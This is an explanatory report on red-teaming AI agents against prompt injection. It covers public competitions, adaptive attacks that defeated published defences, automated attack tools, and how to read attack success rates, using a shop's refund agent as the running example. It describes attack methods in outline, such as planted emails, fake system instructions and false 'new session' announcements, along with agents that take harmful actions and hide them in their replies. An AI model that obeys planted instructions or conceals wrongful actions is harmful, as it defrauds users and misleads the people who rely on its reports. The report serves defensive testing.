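Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security tools, has run two large competitions in which members of the public attacked AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the second, which concerned only planted instructions.

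| | 2025 agent challenge | 2026 indirect prompt injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four weeks | Three weeks |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, with 37 counted in the main results |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| What counted as success | The agent broke one of its rules | In most scenarios, the agent took a harmful action and its reply hid this from the user |
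| Judging | Automated, with appeals to government experts | A program checked the agent's actions; a language model scored its reply |

In a 2025 red-team exercise, participants attacked agents that had simulated tools and explicit rules, without knowing which model each agent used. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to get it to reveal another patient's data. The shop has a similar worry about its customers' addresses. Participants got every model to break its rules in every scenario it faced.

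Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. These overall figures don't cover the same goals, because one of the four categories of violation had no planted attacks, but the gap is wide in each of the other three. For forbidden actions, the category that includes a wrongful payment, the rates were 36.8% for planted instructions and 4.2% for direct requests. A shop that tests its agent only by making direct requests as a customer would miss the more effective attack.

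In the second competition, attackers controlled part of one outside source, such as the body of an email. They could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent messages, and a planted email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lowest rate, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Participants kept finding successful attacks against each model at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that they were running out of ideas. Models of similar general ability differed widely in how well they resisted attack, so a high score on reasoning tests is a poor reason to expect a model to be secure.

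Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because real attackers know less about the conversation. The organisers also favoured the attackers by asking vendors to turn off their filters and by switching off reasoning in most models. However, the rates are averages over every attempt, including poor ones by beginners. A skilled attacker could do better than average even with less information, so the shop shouldn't treat 8.5% as a ceiling.

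### Attacks the user never sees

People who rely on an agent usually read its final reply, not the log of its actions. For most scenarios in the second competition, an attack therefore had to pass two checks. A program determined whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included concealment, and every score had to exceed 7.

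The second test excluded many attacks in which the model had already taken the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second test in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 rarely took the harmful action, and when it did, its reply passed only 24% of the time. The threshold of 7 was based on experience with earlier competitions and wasn't tuned on this data, so small differences between models mean little.

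If the refund agent pays a fraudster, the shop loses money whether or not the customer notices. The shop should count every wrongful payment and record separately whether the agent's reply gave any sign of it. That record indicates how much the shop can rely on customers to report attacks.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. But of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2025 organisers had also found that attacks on robust models tended to carry over best.

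One possible explanation is that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits something basic about how models follow instructions, while weaker models also fall for simpler tricks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a post for Gray Swan, concludes that an attacker who breaks the most robust model will probably break everything. This is a stronger claim than the data support, because the result rests on 44 attacks, and more than half of them failed on some models. Each attack also ran only once per model, and participants could adapt a successful attack on one model to others during the competition, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

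A few attacks needed hardly any adapting. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Popular methods in 2025 included imitating system instructions, imitating the model's own reasoning, and falsely announcing that a new session had begun. All exploit the model's inability to separate instructions from content.

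If the shop's red-teamer breaks the strongest candidate model, she should try the same attacks on the cheaper ones, because they may well work there too. If she tests only a cheap model, she will learn little about a stronger one. When the shop changes models, it should rerun its old attacks and design new ones for the replacement.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions help most with models that already resist known attacks, because participants keep inventing new attacks and tailoring them to the target. Gray Swan planned to run further rounds quarterly, with new scenarios and current models, and to test models with reasoning on and off. The published ranking covers models from 2025, so buyers shouldn't rely on it now.

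### Who tests, for how long and for what reward

All 63 attacks based on the simulation template came from one participant, without whom several models might have looked safer. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results overall. A count of 464 participants is therefore weaker evidence of thorough testing than it seems.

Exercises vary so much that their results are hard to compare. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some required no expertise, while others used licensed professionals or security practitioners. Engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some organisers paid a fixed sum, some offered prizes, and some appealed to people's wish to make AI safer.

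The steady pace of successes in the 2026 competition suggests that testing has no natural stopping point. The shop should set the number of days in advance and report it with the findings, as in "No leak in five days by one tester with access to the logs," so that readers can judge the claim.

Rewards also affect what testers try. The 2025 organisers gave prizes for the total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. The prize for being first encourages testers to try targets that nobody has broken, but rewarding quantity encourages them to repeat one trick with small changes. If the shop paid its red-teamer for each success, she might hand in 50 versions of the planted email. It would do better to pay her by the day, perhaps with a bonus for finding a new kind of weakness.

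NIST's generative AI profile, quoted by the testing software company Promptfoo, links the quality of red-teaming to the testers' background and expertise. Promptfoo also gives a reason to involve the legal and marketing departments: Air Canada was held liable for advice its chatbot gave a customer. A shop could form a small team from a security specialist, someone from the fraud department, and people who write its customers' languages. A lawyer can help without attacking the system, by recognising when a polite answer has committed the shop to a refund.

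### How the wording of the brief changes the result

Feffer and colleagues then tested whether the instructions themselves affect what an exercise finds. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite each one for physical harm, psychological harm, and harm to people's autonomy. Each kind of harm had three levels of detail, from a broad category to one specific harm, which produced 45 versions in total. They used the same model again, with identical settings throughout, to turn each version into 100 attacks and run them against five target models. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

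| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Broad and specific instructions had higher average success rates than intermediate ones, but the rise at the most specific level came only from psychological harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success fell steadily as instructions became more specific. On one well-guarded model, the success rate for physical harms fell from 13.9% with a broad instruction to 5.3% when the instruction named a particular poison.

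The kind of harm mattered nearly as much as the target model. Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Both estimates are rough because they rest on three kinds of harm and five models. The main patterns also appeared when a more capable commercial model was the attacker or target.

Feffer and colleagues used programs as attackers, and they say their simulations can't replace research with people. They deliberately varied only the harm and its level of detail. Length, examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so another difference between the five sources may explain part of the effect these features seemed to have. The result for definitions is especially doubtful as advice for human teams. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may make the programs refuse, and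 a hired tester is unlikely to refuse for that reason.

A brief limits the harms an exercise can find. The shop could give one tester an open brief to make the agent do anything that would hurt the shop or its customers. It could give another a specific brief to divert a refund on someone else's order. The first tester might find a failure that nobody had listed, and the second would test the most worrying route properly. Whoever judges the results still needs a definition of harm, even if the testers work without one. Both briefs belong in the report, because a reader who sees only "no leaked addresses" can't tell whether anyone was asked to look for leaks.

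## Automating the attacks

The red-teamer sent her planted email 20 times and then shortened it by hand, retesting each version. A program could send hundreds of versions in a morning and log every one. Whether it finds anything she would have missed depends on how it chooses what to try next.

### The attack loop

Most automated attacks repeat one cycle. An attacker program, usually a language model, proposes an input, and the target system responds. A judge scores the response, and the score guides the next proposal. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) credits Perez and colleagues, who ran the 2022 DeepMind exercise against Gopher, with pioneering the use of language models to red-team other models.

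*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most attack methods as a cycle of trying attacks, scoring the results and using the scores to produce better attacks. Search programs do this by rewriting their best attacks so far, while reinforcement learning changes the attacking model so that it produces more inputs like those that scored well. Gradient methods also follow the cycle, but Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for text because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Human testers follow it too when they learn from each reply.

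For one goal, such as diverting a refund, a search against the refund agent could look like this:

```
stored    = known attacks and the red-teamer's own
successes = none
runs      = 0
quiet     = 0        # runs since the last new kind of success

while runs < 800 and quiet < 200:
    parent  = choose from stored, mostly high scorers
    attack  = attacker rewrites parent, using its feedback
    restore the mailbox and order database
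    trace   = target handles attack
    harm    = judge scores trace, from 0 to 1
    novelty = 1 - similarity to the nearest success
              (1 if there are no successes yet)
    add attack to stored, with score = harm * novelty
    runs  = runs + 1
    quiet = quiet + 1
    if harm = 1:
        if novelty > 0.5: quiet = 0
        add attack to successes
```

The search stops after 800 runs, or earlier if 200 runs in a row produce no new kind of success. Nasr and colleagues also capped their search at 800 attempts per scenario, and its results usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

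The judge gives partial credit because nearly all early attacks fail, and the attacker couldn't learn from a plain "no" which failure came closest. The red-teamer's early near miss, when the agent asked about a "new account", might score 0.4.

The novelty term prevents the search from filling up with copies. Suppose variants of the planted email succeed in 35 of 100 runs and entirely new ideas in 1 of 100 (invented figures). If the program scores only success, variants score 35 times as much, so it will use almost all its runs on them, much like a red-teamer paid for each success. With the novelty term, a successful close copy with a novelty of 0.02 scores only 0.02 points, so 100 runs of copies score 0.7 points, while 100 runs of new ideas score about 1. The code multiplies success by novelty because adding them would reward strange text that does no harm.

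Similarity should depend on the route into the system, the pretext and the tool the agent misused. If it depended on wording, the attacker could earn the reward by paraphrasing. Nasr and colleagues used the MAP-Elites search method, which keeps the best candidate of each kind so that unusual ones survive. It beat a single pool of candidates in only a few settings, and they doubt that the search algorithm affects the success rate much. A shop that wants a list of different weaknesses has more reason to care about variety than a researcher who needs one success per scenario.

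### Scanners, frameworks and trained attackers

A *scanner* replays known attacks. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) presents a free scanner of the same name from the chip company NVIDIA. Each of its probes sends prompts aimed at one kind of weakness, sometimes thousands in a run, and detectors check the replies for telltale words or pass them to a trained classifier. Other components paraphrase or re-encode the prompts. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) suggests the scanner for a team that has just released an internal chatbot and wants to test it with hardware the team already owns.

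Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed plan makes an audit brittle, and that a keyword detector detects only the problem it was written to detect. They therefore added a few adaptive probes, including a model trained on conversations in which other models had failed.

A *framework* supplies the parts of the loop for testers to assemble. Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, which is free to use. The tester picks a target, a goal, an attacking model and a scorer. PyRIT then runs the conversation until the scorer detects success or the conversation reaches a turn limit. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* covers strategies such as escalating gradually from a harmless start, or exploring several lines of conversation and dropping the weak ones. The attacking model works best without content moderation, since a moderated model may refuse to write attacks.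 Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT helped their team move from fully manual testing to manual testing with automated support. Automation also lets them do more runs, which helps them estimate how often a failure occurs.

PyRIT tests what a model writes. It does not itself run an agent's tools, track the agent's state or enforce permissions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026). A tester who tells a model to imagine that it has a refund tool learns little about the real tool. But Microsoft lets users connect PyRIT to their own targets, so the shop could connect it to the staged copy and write a scorer that reads the payment records.

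A *trained attacker* gets better at attacking with practice. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train such an attacker, a language model that writes planted instructions for the agent in OpenAI's web browser. Before attacking, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which returns everything the agent would think and do in response. The model then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary. In one successful attack, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

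OpenAI trained the browser agent against these attacks and used records of them to improve its other safeguards. The company says the attacker can produce harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps and has found strategies that did not appear in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. OpenAI does not report success rates, costs, or how long the human testers worked, so outsiders can't judge how much better the trained attacker was than the human testers.

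| | Scanner | Framework | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A connection to the target and a choice of probes | A connection, a goal, an attacking model, a scorer and a turn limit | A strong model to train, a simulator of the target and a reward |
| Outputs | A log of all prompts and replies, a list of hits, and a summary by type of risk | Scored conversations, from which the team writes its own report | Records of successful attacks, and an attacker to use on the next version |
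| Cost | Low | More requests for each attack, a second model, and staff time to adapt it | High; needs people who can train models |
| Typical misses | New attacks, business rules, harm that the reply doesn't show | Tool use, permissions and slow changes in behaviour, unless the tester adds them | Anything that the simulator or the reward leaves out |

Training an attacker makes sense for a company that runs one agent for millions of users. The shop can get most of the benefit from a framework and a rented model.

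### Why fixed attacks overstate security

Once an attack is public, developers can train a model to refuse it or tune a filter to catch it. The system then passes tests that use that attack, though a differently worded attack may still work.

Nasr and 13 colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested twelve published defences, choosing and tuning an attack for each one. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and some rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

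Part of this work used AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated offices and banks. The table shows selected results for two models. *PIGuard* is a filter. *MELON* runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again.

| Model and defence | Tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
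|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, user's request repeated after outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |

A buyer who relied on the fixed attack would conclude that GPT-5 Mini needs no defence. PIGuard makes the search harder, but Gemini completes little more than half as many tasks with it as without it, which few shops would accept.

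The comparison makes the adaptive attack look somewhat stronger than it is. The fixed attack is a single template, while the search had up to 800 attempts per scenario and counted as successful if any of them worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns against treating rates from such different procedures as measurements of the same thing. Some of the gap comes from repeated attempts rather than adaptation, and the table doesn't show how much. The distinction matters less to a defender, since a criminal can also make many attempts.

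Nasr and colleagues also left out one family of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside material. Planted text then cannot add a step, so most of the chosen attacks would have been certain to fail. These designs suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read an email before it knows what to do. The study is strong evidence against relying on prompts, training and filters, but it provides no evidence against limits that the model cannot override, such as a refund tool whose own code pays only the account that paid for the order.

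### Cost and realism

Adaptive testing can take many queries and a lot of human work. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known gradient method that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a 20-token ending for a single prompt. Their own search needed far less, with medians between 13 and 110 attempts across the defences and models they tested. Those medians exclude the scenarios where it never succeeded. Query counts also leave out the human work of studying each defence and adjusting the attack.

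A harder objection is that few real attackers get this much feedback. The search against the filters received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. A stranger who plants an email in the shop's mailbox sees almost nothing of the result, because the agent replies to the customer. At best he learns days later that some money has arrived, and somebody may notice his other emails in the meantime.

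Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows the design, because secrets leak and attackers have time. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented computers is not secure. Knowing the design also made less difference than one might expect. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge. A fraudster could also rent the model the shop uses, build a rough imitation of the refund agent, and practise on it unseen.

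Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who did not know which defences they faced. In the part of the contest that overlapped with the search, at least one person succeeded in each scenario. Some defences still made individual attempts less likely to succeed. With MELON, the share of submissions that worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With the filter PromptGuard, the success rate was higher on five of six models than in the undefended challenge. A filter can hardly help an attacker, so the participants had probably improved with practice, or different people had taken part.

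In its advice on inputs designed to mislead a model, OWASP instead has testers search for as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to. This estimates the shop's actual risk better, if the shop guesses the attacker's patience correctly. A company that sells a defence to thousands of customers should use the stricter standard, because one determined person may attack them all. The shop can use both, with a generous search to learn whether a safeguard can fail and a restricted one to learn whether a fraudster with an email account could make it fail.

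### People compared with programs

Two studies from 2025 measured both kinds of attacker. They seem to contradict each other.

Nasr and colleagues compared their search with the contest participants on 29 scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. But up to 500 people attempted each scenario, while the search ran only once. Of the three individuals who tried every scenario, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A company that hires one tester is therefore unlikely to match the results of a large group.

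Mulla and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 hacking challenges. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their attack, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the users chose their own method. Someone who writes a program for a puzzle is probably more skilled and determined than someone who types a few messages and leaves. Mulla and colleagues also began by labelling sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with over 1,000 as automated, so people who gave up quickly counted against the manual method. The same rule makes manual work look fast, since anyone who solved a puzzle in a few messages counted as manual. The paper reports median solving times of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. It calls this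 a 5.2-fold difference, but the ratio of those figures is nearly eight.

Taken together, the studies suggest different strengths:

- **Breadth.** Programs try many more variations. Automated sessions in Dreadnode's data averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual ones 8. One program extracted a forbidden database table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped.
- **Novelty.** Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their search's attacks, whereas OpenAI reports new ones from its trained attacker. A search that only rewrites emails also cannot discover a new way into the system. Someone had to notice that the refund agent reads old mail before any program could exploit it.
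- **Repeatability.** A program can run again next month with the same settings, which no tester can do. Its results still vary a good deal between runs, so one failed search proves little.
- **Price.** Neither study gives the cost of a finding. Attempts are a poor substitute, because a person's attempt takes minutes of paid time and a program's may cost a few cents.

The human advantage may have shrunk since these studies. OpenAI expects its attacker to improve as the model behind it gets stronger, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 found their own way in. An organization that gives an attacking agent that much freedom needs the containment described earlier.

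Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find promising ideas and then use programs to explore variations. Their figures don't obviously support this, because purely automated efforts solved 76.9% of challenges and mixed efforts only 63.1%. Users may have mixed methods mainly on challenges they had already failed to solve with one method. The advice does suit the refund agent, where the red-teamer found the route and a program can look for other messages that exploit it.

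### Automation before a release

The shop needs a short test that runs after every change and a longer one before each release. All quantities here are invented.

The short test replays 60 fixed attacks three times each. Some come from a scanner's collection, and others are planted emails sent through the staged copy's normal mail route. At ten emails a minute, the 180 runs take 18 minutes, so developers get results soon after editing the system prompt. A script reads the payment records after each run, and any wrongful payment blocks the change. The test also includes 20 legitimate requests to catch false refusals. The Cloud Security Alliance ran PyRIT from an ordinary software-testing tool, so the shop can add the test to the checks its developers already use.

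The longer test runs the attack loop before a release and whenever the shop changes the model, a tool or a permission. With five goals and at most 800 runs for each, it takes up to 4,000 runs, or just under seven hours. That fits into a working day, when someone can watch the boundary of the test environment. Each run costs €0.10 for the target, the attacker and the judge, so the whole test costs at most €400, about the same as half a day of the red-teamer's time. Building it might take an engineer two weeks.

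The attacking program should control only what an outsider controls, such as the text of an email and the name of its sender. During the main search, it has access to the agent's full records and the filter's scores. For the most harmful goal, the shop then repeats the search, telling the program only whether a refund reached the attacker's account. If only the first search succeeds, the weakness is real but an outsider would have more trouble finding it. The shop should still repair it, though perhaps after any weakness that both searches found.

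A person then reads every attack that the judge marked as successful, because a program that optimises a score will also find attacks that the judge scores wrongly. Nasr and colleagues checked all of theirs by hand for this reason. The red-teamer groups the attacks by cause, repeats each kind 20 times and writes one finding record per cause. For example, 90 successful emails that all depend on the refund tool accepting a stranger's account would go in one record, because the developers have one fault to repair.

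After the repair, the shop replays the old attacks as part of its regression suite. It also runs the search again from the start, in case the repair blocks only the original wording of those attacks.

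## Reading attack success rates

In this invented example, the shop now has several attack success rates for its refund agent. The candidate agent wrongly paid on 5 of 200 fraudulent emails (2.5%), the red-teamer's planted email diverted a refund in 7 of 20 runs (35%), and a single message naming ten orders diverted 4 of the 10 refunds (40%). Each rate is correct, but a manager who asks how often attacks succeed needs to know what each one counts before using it.

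### What a rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate, like the survival rate in a clinical trial. The shop runs its tests to learn about emails it has not yet received, just as doctors run a trial to learn about future patients. What an ASR estimates depends on the success criterion, the distribution of goals (what attackers want and how often) and the conditions, such as what attackers know, how many attempts they get and how the system is set up.

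Two rates can be compared only if they estimate matching quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate doesn't show which treatment is better. Similarly, the shop can't conclude from rates of 35% and 2.5% that planted messages are 14 times as dangerous as fraudulent claims, because the benchmark sent 200 different emails once each, while the red-teamer repeated one email that she had already refined until it worked.

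Identical procedures can still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the companies' rules forbids a model from answering. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The study that introduced the set had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that jailbreaks defeat OpenAI's ban.

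Comparisons between categories are also hard to interpret, because nobody has checked that the requests in each are equally difficult. If the shop wrote crude requests for refunds and clever ones for addresses, its agent would seem worse at protecting addresses. The difference would be meaningful if both groups were samples of what real attackers send.

### Attempts and goals

Suppose the shop tests its agent five times on each of 40 emails with planted messages, and the agent pays the wrong person in 11 of the 200 runs. The success rate per attempt is 5.5%. All 11 wrongful payments came from four emails, which succeeded five, three, two and one times. Each email targets a different order, so the shop counts each as a separate goal. Attackers reached 4 of the 40 goals, so the success rate per goal is 10%.

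ASR@N is the share of goals reached at least once when each is attempted N times. The 10% is therefore an ASR@5, while the 5.5% estimates ASR@1. To get the expected number of wrongful refunds, the shop can multiply the rate per attempt by the number of fraudulent emails it expects. For address disclosures, ASR@N is more informative because one disclosure is enough to put a customer in danger.

You can't predict ASR@N from ASR@1 alone. If attempts are independent and have the same chance *p* of success on every goal, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>. Suppose two systems both have an ASR@1 of 5%. If each attempt on the first system has a 5% chance of success on every goal, 100 attempts per goal reach 99.4% of goals. If attacks on the second system always succeed on 5% of goals and never on the rest, 100 attempts per goal still reach only 5%.

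Most real systems are somewhere in between. In the 2026 competition on planted instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt, yet participants broke it in about a third of the scenarios.

Researchers can mistake the effect of more attempts for a better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues attacked Llama 2 13B Chat by varying its text-sampling settings. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89%, against 31% for a well-known gradient method. But for each goal, their method drew eight responses under each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, while the gradient method got only one response. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

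To separate the two effects, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 100 harmful requests again and drew 49 responses to each under every setting. The success rate of single responses stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. A higher temperature reduced the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others. Small chances matter when attempts are repeated, because a 5% chance per attempt becomes a 92% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts.

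They sent another 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. In a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most had stayed below 60%. The studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the best jailbreak works better than repeating the plain request. Still, anyone who presents a new attack that uses many attempts should show that it beats such repetition. The result is less alarming for the refund agent, because a fraudster can't raise the temperature the shop has set.

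### Estimating many attempts from a few

Running each of the 40 emails 1,000 times would take 40,000 runs, or about 67 hours at ten emails a minute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER for predicting the result from fewer attempts. One motivation was that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, for example, randomly scrambling and capitalising letters had a lower ASR@1 than a trained attacker but overtook it by the 15th attempt.

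The method assumes that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution across goals. This distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The tester makes *n* attempts at each goal and counts the successes. A program then fits a Beta-Binomial model by finding the α and β that make those counts most likely.

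A goal with chance θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)<sup>N</sup>. Averaged over the Beta distribution, the share of surviving goals shrinks roughly in proportion to N<sup>−α</sup> when N is large. Going from *n* to N attempts therefore multiplies the surviving share by (n/N)<sup>α</sup>, which gives the formula:

```
ASR@N = 1 - (1 - ASR@n) × (n/N)^α
```

Suppose attackers reach 40% of goals within 100 attempts per goal, and the fitted α is 0.3. The surviving share, meaning the goals not yet reached, is 60%. Increasing the attempts to 1,000 multiplies that share by (100/1,000)<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 0.50. About 30% of goals then survive, so the predicted ASR@1,000 is about 70%.

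A small α means that many goals have a near-zero chance of success, so the attacker's success rate rises slowly with further attempts. With α = 0.1 the same calculation gives 52%, and with α = 1 it gives 94%. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although they write at one point that it grows rapidly. At α = 0.3, an attacker would need about 39,000 attempts per goal to achieve 90% of goals.

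Using each goal's observed success rate is simpler, but if all 100 attempts at a goal fail, the estimated chance of success is zero, and the tester would predict that no further attempt will ever succeed. When Feng and colleagues used this approach to predict ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per goal, the predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average.

The paper's own method did much better. The abstract and results give its average error as 1.66 percentage points, while the introduction gives 1.25. The results cover twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, and the errors do average 1.66, so 1.66 is the figure to use. The worst prediction was 82.5% when the true value was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, which is more dangerous for a defender than predicting too high.

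The good average depends on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere:

- **The Beta distribution fits.** It passed a statistical test in nine of the twelve combinations. The predictions remained fairly accurate in the others.
- **Attempts are independent.** An attacker who learns from each reply raises his chance as he goes, so the formula may underestimate him.
- **Every goal can fall eventually.** If the refund tool's code makes 40% of the shop's goals impossible, ASR@N can never exceed 60%, and the 70% prediction must be wrong. Feng and colleagues give an extended formula for such cases.
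- **The attack, target, judge and mix of goals stay the same.** The shop has to fit α again after it changes any of them.

The tests used 159 harmful requests to GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, both old models, and none involved an agent with tools. Published figures for planted instructions show a similar slowdown. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Between ten and 100 attempts, the share of scenarios in which no attack had succeeded fell from 66.4% to 37%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.25. Two points can't show whether the formula fits, and some scenarios may resist any number of attempts.

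### When no attack succeeds

If 300 attempts all fail, the observed success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which 300 straight failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all 300 fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. This equals 5% when *p* = 0.99%, so the upper bound is about 1%. When every attempt fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

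A 1% attack success rate may be too high for a refund agent. At that rate, a fraudster who sends 1,000 emails would get about ten wrongful refunds, worth up to €1,000. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success.

The bound also depends on how the shop chose its attempts. If it ran 30 emails ten times each, and every email either always worked or never did, it would have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound would be 9.5%. The bound applies only to attacks like the ones tested, so it does not cover an attacker who adapts.

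### When the judge is wrong

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real successes it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of failed attacks it correctly clears. If *p* is the true rate, the observed rate is on average:

```
observed = sensitivity × p + (1 - specificity) × (1 - p)
```

Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and an attack truly succeeds 1% of the time. In 10,000 attempts, the judge catches 90 of the 100 real successes but also flags 198 of the 9,900 failures. The observed success rate is 288 in 10,000, or 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flagged attempts are false alarms.

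Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

```
p = (observed + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)
```

Here, (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) gives back 1%. If the result is negative, the tester should set it to zero and suspect that the judge is too inaccurate to measure a rate this low.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's error rates. The shop's leak judge caught 15 of 20 leaks and wrongly flagged 4 of 80 harmless replies, so its estimated sensitivity is 75% and its estimated specificity is 95%. If it flags 8% of replies in a new test, the corrected rate is 4.3% (invented figures). But with only 80 harmless replies, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 12%, which would put the corrected rate at 8.2% at the low end and zero at the high end. The shop would learn more by having an employee read every flagged reply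 and a random sample of the others.

False alarms inflate ASR@N even more, because each attempt is another chance for one. Suppose no attack ever works and the same judge wrongly flags 2% of attempts at random. After 100 attempts per goal, about 87% of goals would appear to have been reached. Someone should therefore confirm at least one flagged success for each goal before counting it as reached.

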